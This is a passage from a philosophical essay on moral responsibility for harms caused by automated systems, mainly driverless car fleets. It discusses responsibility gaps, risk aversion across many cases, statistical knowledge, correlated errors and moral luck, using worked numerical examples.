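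Königs adds that any gaps that do exist are fairly harmless. Critics fear that gaps would remove people's reasons to be careful, but there is no gap when someone has been careless, and that person could still face blame, damages and punishment. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Much of this dispute is about the meaning of “gap”. Königs uses it to mean only that nobody is responsible because the system acted autonomously. He says that if a gap also required that someone ought to be responsible, he would deny that gaps exist.

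Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists. He therefore rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process. People often hold others to account, he says, so that "the future is better than the past" (quoted in *Find the Gap*), and not because anyone deserves to suffer. In a companion paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he treats reactions such as disappointment, and the demand for an apology, as ways of locating responsibility.

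A cyclist can ask a company to explain a close pass before she knows who set the passing distance. However, people tend to demand answers from whoever is nearest, and Elish's cases show that this may be a pilot or safety driver with little control. A demand for reasons can start the search for a responsible person, but identifying that person still requires evidence about who decided what.

These writers agree that a machine's autonomy doesn't by itself free the people behind it from responsibility. Himmelreich holds those people responsible for the risk, while Porter thinks they can be responsible for the harm itself. The difference would matter to Tom, who might reasonably want an apology for his injured shoulders as well as an explanation of the care home's approach to risk.

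### Responsibility that nobody had before

The view that nothing moves also leaves out the control a company gains over its fleet as a whole. By Himmelreich's definition, a company with working software controls whether all its cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres, because they will if it gives that order and won't if it orders one metre instead. When people drove, nobody had that control over how much room drivers as a whole left cyclists.

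A pattern of passes can involve value choices that do not arise in any single pass. Suppose drivers leave cyclists 1.6 metres in one village and 0.8 metres in another, with equally many passes in each. The invented figures below give the chance of a collision.

| Gap | Collisions per million passes |
|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 10 |
| 1.2 m | 2 |
| 1.6 m | 1 |

A company now replaces all the drivers and sets the gap at 1.2 metres, the previous average. Average collisions fall from 5.5 per million passes to 2, but the risk doubles in the considerate village and falls by four-fifths in the other. No driver could make one village more dangerous for the sake of the other, so no driver had to decide whether to do so. The company did decide that, whether or not anyone there noticed, and it could have set 1.6 metres everywhere by accepting longer journeys or closer passes to oncoming cars.

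Responsibility moves only when one person takes over something that another person was responsible for. The drivers were responsible for their own passes, at least so far as their habits were up to them, and they still are. The company's responsibility for how risk is divided between the two villages is new. The same would be true if it trained its cars on local driving and kept the old gap in each village, since it could have changed the pattern and chose not to.

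This also affects how a company can defend itself. If it had merely taken over the drivers' responsibility, it might only need to show that its vehicles are no more dangerous than the drivers were. Because it can control the pattern, it also has to explain why it did not choose a better one. Simpson and Müller similarly require autonomous weapons to be as safe as technology allows, not just safer than soldiers.

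Automation can still move responsibility when someone already controlled the pattern of decisions. Suppose a hospital committee used to set the level of risk at which doctors offered a certain drug. The hospital then buys software whose maker has fixed that threshold. The maker is now answerable for the choice the committee used to make, and the hospital is answerable for buying software it could not adjust.

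## Whether settling many cases at once changes the right choice or the blame

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug to one patient weighs its benefit against its side effects. A hospital committee that sets a threshold for prescribing it weighs the same things for thousands of patients, and a software firm that sells one threshold to many hospitals may do so for millions. Deciding for more patients might change which threshold is right, or it might make the firm more blameworthy than the doctor when a patient suffers a side effect that both foresaw.

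### For whom the machine decides

A machine that cannot itself be morally responsible makes decisions on somebody's behalf, and Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that it is often unclear whose. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine may stand in for the individual who would otherwise have faced the situation, such as a driver or the coordinator of a local rescue service, or for whoever can control many machines at once, such as the designers or a regulator. The answer determines which decision the designers should consider. If a self-driving car acts for its driver, they should ask what to do about one person stumbling at the roadside, but if it acts for a regulator, they should ask what will happen when a whole fleet meets thousands of such people.

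Settling many cases at once often doesn't change which design is right. If it is right to hit a parked car rather than a child, it is right every time. When one user's choice affects another's safety, as with Gogoll and Müller's selfish settings, each user has her own reason to accept a common rule. But Thoma argues that the number of cases does matter when outcomes are uncertain, because someone who chooses once may reasonably be more cautious than an organisation that makes the same choice thousands of times.

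Someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 is risk-averse, since the gamble is worth £150 on average. She may prefer it because the first £100 would do her more good than the next £200. That explanation doesn't apply to lives if each counts equally. A person who still prefers to save one life for certain, when a gamble would save more on average, has what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion. A risk-neutral person chooses by the average alone.

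Designers of AI systems normally aim for risk neutrality. They score the possible outcomes and program or train the system to maximize the expected score. Thoma thinks few of them notice that this is a choice, and that risk neutrality makes most sense if the machine acts for whoever controls all the cases.

### One rescue and a hundred

In her first example, an automated rescue centre has to send a team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved at Accident 2 is

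0.5 × 3 = 1.5,

so a risk-neutral centre always goes there. Thoma believes that many people, even with time to think, would go to Accident 1, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of success at Accident 2 to 34%. The expected number is then 1.02, and a risk-neutral centre still gives up a certain rescue for it.

If someone has to settle a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent, going to Accident 1 every time saves exactly 100 people. Going to Accident 2 every time saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the hundred attempts succeed. With even odds on each attempt, the probability of that is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300. Thoma gives it as less than 0.5%, so her case is stronger than she says.

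| Number of choices | Saved by always taking the certain rescue | Expected number saved by always gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Thoma concludes that insisting on the certain rescue a hundred times would be unreasonably cautious.

How many cases this takes depends on how much better the gamble is. Let d be its average advantage per case and s the standard deviation of its result, a measure of how widely the result varies. The chance that gambling does worse falls to about 1% when the number of cases reaches roughly

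n = (2.33 × s / d)².

In the original example, d is 0.5 and s is 1.5, so about 50 cases are enough. When the chance of success is 34%, d is only 0.02, and about 27,000 cases are needed. Even after a hundred such cases, there is a 46% chance that the gamble will have saved fewer people than the certain rescue. A rescue service that faces this dilemma a few times a year has too few cases to justify the 34% gamble by large numbers, even if one office controls every decision.

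### Changing lanes

Thoma's second example is a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. Someone is stumbling along the side of the road ahead, and a car carrying two people is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying means 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes means 0.002, so a risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, to rule out killing two people.

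Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in the lane leads to 300 expected deaths and changing lanes to 200. The standard deviation is about 17 deaths for staying. It is 20 for changing lanes, which leads to about 100 crashes, with a standard deviation of 10, that kill two people each. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 people is 0.14%, slightly more than the 0.1% that Thoma gives as an upper limit. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is 0.7%. If the two policies ran side by side on separate sets of 100,000 cases, changing lanes would kill more people than staying about once in 10,000 trials.

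The arithmetic supports Thoma, but the intuition about a single case is less convincing here than in the rescue example. Staying in lane is three times as likely to kill somebody, so anyone who prefers it is acting as though killing two people were more than three times as bad as killing one. In the rescue example, someone who prefers the certain rescue only has to act as though saving three people were less than twice as good as saving one.

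Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Thoma cites as one that allows for pure risk aversion, makes the difference clearer. On this theory a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus the possible improvement, and the improvement is multiplied by a function of its probability. A cautious person might use the square of the probability. The rescue gamble is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, so she takes the certain rescue. In the car, counting each death as −1, she values the two options at

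staying: −1 + 0.997² × 1 = −0.0060,

changing lanes: −2 + 0.999² × 2 = −0.0040.

She changes lanes, as a risk-neutral person would. Only a far more extreme aversion to the worst outcome would keep her in her lane.

No company is likely to face this exact choice 100,000 times either, since two or three hundred people would die. If it came up a hundred times, changing lanes would have a 9% chance of turning out worse than staying and a 23% chance of turning out better, and otherwise the two would turn out equal. But a large company makes many other risky choices, and good and bad luck will tend to cancel out across them, so it can treat even a rare manoeuvre as one of many cases.

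Thoma allows in a note that an individual who faces the same risk very often might also have to be risk-neutral. But even for a driver who often overtakes cyclists, a collision is still a one-off risk. If leaving a narrower gap adds one collision in ten million passes, and she makes a thousand passes a year for fifty years, she has only a 0.5% chance of ever causing that extra collision.

### The people in danger

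The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who would refuse a single favourable bet but accept a hundred such bets. These preferences are hard to make consistent within standard rational choice theory. Thoma replies that nobody in her examples has to be inconsistent, because the cautious driver and the risk-neutral designer are different people facing different decisions.

One argument for letting drivers decide how cautious the car should be is that reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, so companies and governments should not impose a single answer. Users could then adjust a setting for risk as well as one for ethics. If that is impossible, designers might adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, as people often do when choosing for someone whose wishes they do not know. In the lane example, this would mean accepting about 100 extra deaths in 100,000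 cases.

The argument would be stronger if the users were the ones in danger. In both of Thoma's examples the danger falls on other people. Suppose that the four accident victims could choose the rescue centre's policy before knowing who would be in which accident. The certain rescue gives each of them a 1/4 chance of living. The gamble gives each of them

3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

Even a very cautious person has no reason to prefer a smaller chance of survival, since her only possible outcomes are life and death. In the lane example, someone equally likely to be any of the three people at risk has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and about a 0.07% chance if it changes lanes. Both calculations concern a single case, so the victims have a reason to prefer the risk-neutral policy even if the machine makes the choice only once.

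This reasoning, like the case for Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting, is weaker when people know which position they will be in. A man who walks along the road and never travels by car wants cars to change lanes, while someone who only drives wants them to stay in their lane.

### Sharing responsibility

Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what an automated system does. Thoma thinks her examples challenge this view. If cars are as cautious as their users would be, they will almost certainly kill more people in total than risk-neutral cars would, and it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for a total that makes sense only as the combined result of other people's preferences. If cars are risk-neutral, they will sometimes give up a guaranteed rescue and save nobody, and it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice she would have rejected.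 Thoma argues that anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the decision considered from her own position. Designers and users cannot both have this when their positions call for different programs.

She adds that users are often closer to the harm. They decide whether to use the machine, they may see the accident and have to live with the memory, and someone may have told them to keep watch. This can leave users feeling responsible for a decision they did not control, a burden much like the one Elish describes in pilots and safety drivers.

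The pressure is real if sharing responsibility means being responsible for the same rule, but much weaker if the company and the user are responsible for different things. The company can be responsible for the rule about changing lanes, and the user for choosing to travel in a car she knew would follow it. Thoma accepts that users normally make the final decision to use a machine and may know how it will behave, but she thinks it is natural for them to resist responsibility for a rule that makes sense only for a whole fleet.

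She also allows that designers could try to follow their users' values without giving users any control, but she says the designers would then still bear most of the responsibility. A company that builds cautious cars because its customers are cautious has decided whose preferences to follow. It knows roughly how many extra deaths to expect, and most of those who die will not be its customers. So it can't answer a complaint about the number of deaths by saying that its customers would have wanted the cars to drive that way.

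### The tunnel builders

Whichever policy a company chooses, it can be almost certain that somebody will die under it. *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), by the legal scholar Kenneth Simons, examines how such certainty affects blame by comparing two tunnel builders. The first takes reasonable precautions but knows from experience that a project of this size will almost certainly kill some of the workers. Like the maker of Matthias's lift, she has only statistical knowledge. The second has individualised knowledge, because he knows that going ahead will almost certainly kill a particular worker, and he goes ahead anyway. Although both builders are nearly certain that they will cause a death, most people would let the first carry on if the tunnel was useful enough, and would regard the second as something close to a murderer.

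Simons defends the difference partly by arguing that repeating an act does not by itself make a person more culpable. Suppose each metre of tunnel carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a worker. A builder who digs one metre will probably kill nobody, while one who digs 10,000 metres should expect five deaths and has an over 99% chance of causing at least one. But if every metre is equally useful and she digs each one with equal care, the last is as easy to justify as the first.

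Denying this principle has an odd consequence. If being nearly certain that someone would die made the builder a knowing killer, she could avoid the charge by dividing the tunnel among a thousand contractors. Each would dig ten metres, with a 0.5% chance of killing someone, and none would know that anyone was going to die, but the expected number of deaths would still be five.

A builder who skimps on the supports along the whole tunnel does more wrong than one who skimps on a single metre. This is consistent with the principle, which implies only that the tunnel's length does not turn carelessness into knowing killing.

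Simons also argues that knowingly putting one person in great danger requires a much stronger justification than spreading the same total danger over many people. If a thousand workers each face a 0.1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one, just as it is when one worker is certain to die. But each of the thousand could accept the job for the wages and reasonably expect to survive, while the worker who is certain to die gets nothing that could make up for dying.

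How concentrated the danger is seems to matter more than whether the builder knows the victim's name. If he knows that a blast will kill whoever is on duty in the pump room, not having checked the rota hardly improves his moral position.

A similar problem arises in American tort law, which covers private claims for injury. It generally treats harm as intentional if the person who caused it knew it was substantially certain to follow. Taken literally, this would mean that every large builder intentionally injures workers. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, would avoid this result by limiting the test to people who know they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. A railway company, a knife maker and a landowner who commissions a tall building can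 all confidently predict injuries, but on this approach they do not cause them intentionally.

### What a car maker knows

A company that sets how much room its automated cars leave when passing cyclists is in much the same position as the first tunnel builder. If its chosen gap adds ten collisions over a hundred million passes a year, the company can be nearly certain that some cyclists will be hit, but it does not know which ones. By Simons's principle, this near-certainty does not make the company a knowing wrongdoer. If one driver would be justified in leaving that gap, repetition alone does not make the company blameworthy for leaving it a hundred million times.

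But scale also changes what a careful person would find out. Suppose a study of close passes costs $1 million and would show how to prevent half of the ten collisions, each of which does $500,000 of harm. The company would prevent $2.5 million of harm in the first year, so it would be careless not to do the study. A driver who paid for the same study would prevent one collision every 20,000 years on average, so it would be absurd to expect it of her. The company can therefore deserve blame for a gap that an ordinary driver could leave innocently. The blame is for failing to investigate when the large number of passes made a study worthwhile.

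The company writes its policy with statistical knowledge, but on the road its car responds to information about one particular person. In Thoma's lane example, the sensors detect someone at the roadside, and the software estimates a 0.3% chance of killing that person. This does not give anyone individualised knowledge. Nobody at the company knows that the person exists, and even if someone did, a 0.3% chance is far from a high probability of harm.

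An unavoidable crash is a harder case. Suppose the car's software follows an instruction to steer towards a pedestrian when every alternative is worse, and estimates a 90% chance that this will kill the pedestrian. A driver who did this knowingly would need an extremely strong justification. But the designer never believed that the instruction would probably kill a particular person. When she wrote it, she knew only that a car would some day put somebody in this position.

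It would be strange if writing the instruction earlier let her meet a lower standard, because people could then avoid the stringent one by turning their decisions into standing orders. She has to justify putting one person in great danger, just as the driver would. But she may have a justification that he lacks, because she can also consider what the rule does for everyone before the emergency.

An automatic floodgate in a tunnel shows how this could work. Suppose that the gate closes when water breaks in, drowning one worker on the wrong side and saving twenty behind it. There are 200 workers, any of them could be on either side, and the chance of a flood is 1%. Without the gate, each worker's risk of drowning is

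21/200 × 1% = 0.105%.

With the gate, each person's risk is 1/200 × 1% = 0.005%. When the gate closes, it concentrates the danger on one person, but installing it made that person much safer too. If the same maintenance worker were always on the wrong side, the company could not defend the gate to him this way, because it would make everyone else safer but leave his risk at 1%.

The company may also learn over time who in particular is at risk. Suppose a woman who rides a handcycle, a low cycle pedalled with the arms, writes to say that the company's cars keep passing within half a metre of her. The company still may not know that it will very probably injure her, but it can no longer claim that it could not have known who was in danger. Similarly, if it learns that its cars often fail to detect children at one school crossing, it knows of a small class of potential victims in a localised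 area. If injuries there were substantially certain, the Restatement's comment would no longer protect it.

### When the cases are not independent

Thoma assumes that the outcomes in her examples are independent, and her near-certain results depend on that assumption. Suppose instead that the rescue centre's 50% estimate reflects doubt about whether a new cutting tool works on modern cars. If it works, all hundred rescues succeed; if not, all fail. The gamble still saves 150 people on average, but it has a 50% chance of saving fewer than 100. Repetition doesn't reduce the risk here, so a cautious centre would have the same reason to prefer the certain rescue as in a single case.

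Cars in a fleet share the same software, so they also share its mistakes. If the true chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes is 0.2% and not 0.1%, the "risky" policy kills 400 people in 100,000 cases, compared with 300 for staying. Human drivers misjudge gaps too, but some are too bold and others too timid, so their errors partly cancel out. A company that knows its estimates could all be wrong in the same direction has a reason to be cautious, whatever anyone's attitude to risk. It should also collect evidence from early cases before applying a policy to the whole fleet.

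Errors can also be linked because they fall on the same people. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu makes this objection to discussions of driverless cars that consider one crash at a time. A fleet applies the same preferences in every crash, so decisions that may each be defensible can together burden the same group repeatedly. A rule that minimises harm, for example, would do this to Lin's helmeted motorcyclists.

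Liu takes the idea to an extreme by imagining an "immunity device" that makes driverless cars steer away from whoever carries it. At first, society might give it only to a few people with rare and valuable skills. Then other people would want to buy one. If everybody had the same protection, it would be worthless, so makers would have to sell devices of different ranks, and in an unavoidable crash the car would hit the person with the lower rank. Pedestrians would be paying to avoid a danger that the cars' owners had created.

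The device is far-fetched, but software that recognizes certain people poorly could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose cars pass each of 1,000 cyclists 1,000 times a year, 1% of the passes are dangerously close, and each close pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury. If the close passes are spread evenly, every cyclist gets ten of them and has a 0.1% risk of injury each year. If the software instead always misjudges ten unusual bicycles and handles the rest perfectly, those ten riders get a thousand close passes each, and their yearly risk is about 9.5%. The company can expect about one injury a year either way, so its overall safety record looks the same.

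The second pattern is much harder to justify under Simons's special stringency. The calculation about accident victims who do not know their positions doesn't help the company either, because these riders know which bicycles they own. Liu argues that courts may never deal with such a pattern, since they examine one incident at a time and ask whether somebody breached a duty, and he sees this as a further kind of responsibility gap. If so, the gap is mainly in the law, because a company that could have sorted its close passes by type of bicycle is answerable for the pattern whether or not a court examines it.

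Similar linked errors occur when software decides who gets an opportunity. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness alone does not normally make a decision a moral concern. A conference version of the same name (2021) describes how the people an automated system replaces each had their own criteria, "some good, some bad, and some arbitrary". A good applicant whom one manager rejected for a silly reason could try another. But when many organisations use the same system, it may exclude the same person from all of them.

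Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use the same software, the chance is 10%, so about a hundred of every thousand suitable applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer still makes as many mistakes as before, so it could truthfully say that it had become no less accurate, and an audit of that employer alone would find nothing new.

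The firm that sells the software can see that all ten employers use the same product, and it could reduce the damage, for example by having a person at each company review borderline applicants. It is therefore answerable for the exclusion in a way that no single employer is, even if it never meant anyone to be rejected by all ten.

Creel and Hellman point out that the same thing can happen when organisations use different algorithms based on the same data. The ten employers might buy from ten competing firms, none of which knows what the others' software does. If a mistake in a shared set of records leads all ten products to reject the same woman, no seller controls the pattern, though whoever keeps the records could correct the mistake. If the records are accurate but contain little information about people like her, there may be no single mistake to correct. A regulator could still compare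 the ten products' decisions and find that all of them rejected her.

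## Whether luck in the outcome should count

Whether one person's careless risk hurts anybody usually depends on luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only the missed check to regret, although he was just as negligent and has no control over where children run. Whether a careless setting in a company's cars hurts anybody also depends on luck, but much less for a large fleet than for a single driver.

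### Blame and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on things they control. Most people find some version of this plausible. If a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her once you find out. It seems to follow that two people who differ only in things beyond their control deserve the same assessment. Yet people blame a murderer more than someone who shot at an intended victim and missed because the victim tripped. Nagel and fellow philosopher Bernard Williams used "moral luck" for cases like this, in which luck affects how we judge someone morally, and Williams expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction.

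Nagel distinguishes four kinds of moral luck. Resultant luck concerns how an act turns out, such as whether a driver who neglected to have his brakes checked hits a child. Circumstantial luck concerns the situations a person faces. Someone who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck concerns a person's inclinations and temperament. Causal luck concerns how earlier events determine what someone does, which is the problem of free will. Nagel thinks that the principle that nobody deserves blame for anything that depends on luck would shrink the area in which people are responsible to "an extensionless point". He does not conclude that the principle is false, and he believes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

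A driver who is entirely without fault can also run over a child. Williams observed that such a driver, unlike a bystander, regrets what he did and not just that it happened, and may want to do something for the family. Williams called this agent-regret. Nagel agrees that the driver will feel terrible, but says he has nothing to reproach himself for, so this is not yet a case of moral luck.

If a driverless car kills a child in an accident that nobody could have prevented, it is unclear who would feel agent-regret. The passenger was there but did not steer, and the engineer who chose the setting may read about the death in a report weeks later. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that people should take responsibility for the consequences of their actions even when they are not at fault. She compares this to generosity, because both involve giving more than justice requires. The apologies and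 compensation that Goetze expects from developers would fit Wolf's view, because they do not depend on anyone being to blame.

### Accepting luck or explaining it away

Philosophers who accept resultant moral luck often start from how people react. Michael Moore points out that people resent wrongdoers more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when they themselves have caused harm. He thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka limits the role of luck, because he thinks a person deserves blame only if she could have avoided blame altogether. But if she takes a risk she could have declined, he thinks she may deserve more blame when it turns out badly.

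Robert Hartman argues by analogy that luck in the outcome can affect how blameworthy someone is. Three people each set out to shoot somebody. The first sneezes because of an allergy and never pulls the trigger, the second fires but a bird flies into the bullet's path, and the third hits her target. Hartman thinks the first is less blameworthy than the second, although only luck stopped her from firing. If luck can make the second more blameworthy than the first, he argues, it should also be able to make the third more blameworthy than the second. But someone who doubts that luck affects blame can also deny that the first is less blameworthy than the second, since all three made the same plan and were equally ready to carry it out.

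Those who deny that outcomes affect blame have to explain why they seem to. One explanation is that observers seldom know how determined someone who tries to kill was, and her success is evidence that she was serious. Another is that people copy their moral judgments from the law, where there may be separate reasons to punish completed crimes more severely than attempts.

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility, or what a person is responsible for, from its degree, or how blameworthy she is. On his account, if two truck drivers neglect their brakes and only one kills a child, only that driver is responsible for a death, but both are equally to blame. The child's parents can then ask that driver to account for the death, which is probably what matters most to them, without claiming that he drove worse than others who neglected their brakes.

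Zimmerman goes further than most people would and applies the idea to luck in circumstances and character too. On his view, a man who would have shot his enemy if he had heard the enemy's insults, but was too deaf to hear them, is as blameworthy as a man who heard them and fired. Everyone would then deserve blame for an unknown number of things they never did. Someone can accept Zimmerman's point about outcomes without going this far, but they then need a reason to treat luck in outcomes differently from other kinds of luck.

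In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, David Enoch and Andrei Marmor defend the requirement of control, which they think people should give up only for very strong reasons. Enoch later compared moral choices to a basketball coach's choice of who takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose sensibly depends on what she knew about her players, not on whether the ball goes in. If we can assess the rationality of a choice without looking at its result, it is hard to see why we could not assess its morality the same way. The comparison suits designers particularly well because they choose a policy based on probabilities, before anything has happened.

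### Punishment as a lottery

Someone who thinks luck doesn't change blame might still let it affect punishment. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis imagines two men who each shoot at an enemy with equal effort and malice. Only one succeeds, and the law will punish him much more severely. Lewis asks whether anything could justify the difference in punishment.

He suggests that the law is running a kind of lottery. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that a criminal enters the lottery by attempting the crime, and the draw is whether the bullet hits, which is a matter of luck. Dee and Dum run the same risk of a harsh sentence. If the risk itself is the punishment, they receive the same punishment even though only one of them spends decades in prison.

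A student quoted in Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* objected that equal risks still lead to unequal treatment, because only the loser suffers the extra punishment. The teacher replied that people who lose money in an ordinary lottery can't complain of injustice, since they bought a ticket for the chance of winning. That reply would be stronger if criminals could choose between the lottery and a fixed penalty. Lewis was undecided about whether such a system is just.

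### How people judge the unlucky

The philosophical puzzle depends on the assumption that people blame the unlucky more. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested this with a story similar to one of Nagel's examples, in which someone negligently leaves a baby in a running bath. In their version, a mother called Anna tells her two-year-old son to stand beside the bath while she answers the phone. She comes back five minutes later and finds him drowned. Another mother, Beth, does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

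In the first study, 196 people in the United States each read about one of the mothers and rated her on seven-point scales. Anna got harsher ratings, by 0.39 standard deviations for blame, which is fairly small, and by 0.79 for the punishment she deserved. But when 95 other people read both stories, 87% gave the two mothers the same rating for blame.

Kneer and Machery repeated the experiment with a story closer to a designer's situation. Two toymakers, John and Frank, each switch to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead, and neither has the new paint tested. Frank's paint is safe, but John's contains lead and kills three children. Again, most people who saw both versions blamed the two men equally. The table gives the share of participants who treated the lucky and the unlucky person alike.

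| Story and question | Participants | Equal blame | Equal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, rate each mother | 95 | 87% | 64% |
| Bath, agree or disagree that they are equal | 89 | 87% | 52% |
| Toymaker, rate each man | 320 | 83% | 55% |

Most people seem to accept the Control Principle for blame when they can compare the two cases, but about half of them do not apply it to punishment.

Another study suggests why people who see only one story judge the unlucky person more harshly. Among 566 participants, those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was fine. The first group was also more inclined to say that the mother should have expected an accident, but not that she did expect one. This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Nobes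 et al. (2023) likewise find that outcomes affect blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, while they affect punishment directly. They also discuss whether this is a bias at all, since an accident can be evidence that the risk was high.

Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants, partly to find ways to reduce the influence of outcomes on people's judgments. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, and in one version a flood then kills a worker and his two children. Asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned what happened helped only a little. The most effective method was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been. The results on blame were less clear-cut than in the earlier experiments. When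 84 people compared the lucky and unlucky farmers directly, more than 60% blamed them equally, but the average difference in blame was still medium-sized because the rest blamed the unlucky farmer more.

These are answers to short hypothetical stories, and what most people think does not settle who deserves blame. But the answers do weaken Moore's argument, because the stronger reaction to harm that he wants to explain may come partly from a mistake about probability. They also matter in practice, since a jury normally hears about one dead cyclist and not about the thousands of drivers who passed cyclists just as closely without incident. When the car belongs to a fleet, the fleet's other passes may be available for comparison.

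### Whether any road user is faultless

Nagel lets luck count against a driver only if the driver did something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that he cannot separate drivers who are at fault from drivers who are not. They note that careful driving reduces the danger to other people but never removes it, and that everyone who uses a car knows this. They also cite Douglas Husak's suggestion that our casual attitude to using cars, especially when we do not need to, may itself be morally questionable. If so, every driver is at least partly at fault, and so is every passenger in a driverless car. Nagel would then have to say that a passenger whose car kills a child is far more to blame than one whose car does not, although both merely took a ride. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin find this ludicrous and expect Nagel would too.

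They add that conduct ranges gradually from perfectly right to outrageously wrong. They think it would be absurd if luck counted for nothing at one end of this range but for a great deal after the slightest step away from it.

The weak point is the claim that everyone is at fault. Taking a known risk isn't always wrong. A father who drives his sick child carefully to hospital puts other people in some danger, but he is right to do so. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin rely on this themselves when they propose a collective levy, saying that users who pay it have done nothing blameworthy. Husak's point may well apply to someone who drives 200 metres to buy a newspaper. But then that driver is at fault for making a needless trip, and it is no longer so ludicrous to treat him differently from the father.

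Nagel also answers the complaint about a sudden jump. He writes that in cases of negligence, blame seems to correspond to a person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. To illustrate, suppose that fault runs from 0 to 1, and that seriousness is 1 when nobody gets hurt and 100 when somebody dies.

| | Fault | Nobody hurt | Somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father driving to hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
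| Passenger on a needless trip | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Driver with neglected brakes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Drunk driver | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |

The last column has no jump, because a tiny fault multiplied by a death is still small. But the drunk driver who gets home safely scores 0.9, less than a tenth of the score of the driver who neglected his brakes and killed a child. Anyone who thinks the drunk driver behaved worse, and deserves more blame for it, must either make the multiplier much smaller or drop it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are therefore right that luck carries too much weight in such judgments, although their argument about faultless drivers does not show it. Nagel hardly defends the multiplication either. He compares it to strict liability, which he says "seems irrational as a moral position".

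### Winnings and losses

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in a 1988 essay that people can be responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when they are not at fault. He reasoned that people take credit for things that go well partly by luck, such as a winning goal or a profitable business, so it is fair that they also answer for things that go badly. He compared acting to betting on how things will turn out, and he considered the arrangement fair to a person who is capable enough to win more often than she loses.

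Honoré's argument fits a maker of driverless cars better than it fits most drivers. The company decides whether to enter the business, collects the profits and can advertise the crashes its cars avoid, so it has little ground for disowning the crashes they cause. The argument is less useful for deciding what is fair to a cyclist, who never joined the bet and receives few of the winnings. It also supports making the company answer for the harm, but does not make the company more blameworthy for an accident that it took every reasonable step to prevent.

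Herstein's *Legal Luck* cites Jeremy Waldron on criticism of luck in negligence law, which makes careless people pay for the harm they cause. In Waldron's 1995 example, two drivers called Fate and Fortune both glance at a shop window for a moment. Fortune drives on without incident, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, leaves him paralysed and has to pay $5 million. That sum reflects the motorcyclist's loss but is far out of proportion to a moment's inattention. The motorcyclist needs the money, but that doesn't mean Fate alone should provide it, because Fortune and everyone else who gets distracted could contribute too. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's levy would do something similar for users of driverless cars.

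No driver can pay perfect attention all the time, so luck also affects whether someone is careless in the first place. Benjamin Zipursky's *Two Dimensions of Responsibility* (2007) mentions a form of moral luck in tort law that he and John Goldberg call "compliance luck", the luck people need to keep meeting the standard of care the law expects. They think Nagel's classification does not quite capture it.

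This excuse applies much less to designers. An engineer may type 0.8 metres instead of 1.8 in a moment's inattention, but the number stays in the software while colleagues review it, test drivers try it and customers complain. If it is still there a year later, the company has had many chances to notice. Waldron's sympathy for Fate therefore extends to the engineer who made the slip, but not to a company that never checked her work.

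### What a fleet does to luck

Suppose that a careless setting kills somebody with a probability of one in a million per car per year, and that deaths are independent of each other. In a fleet of n cars, the chance of at least one death in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Cars with the setting | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
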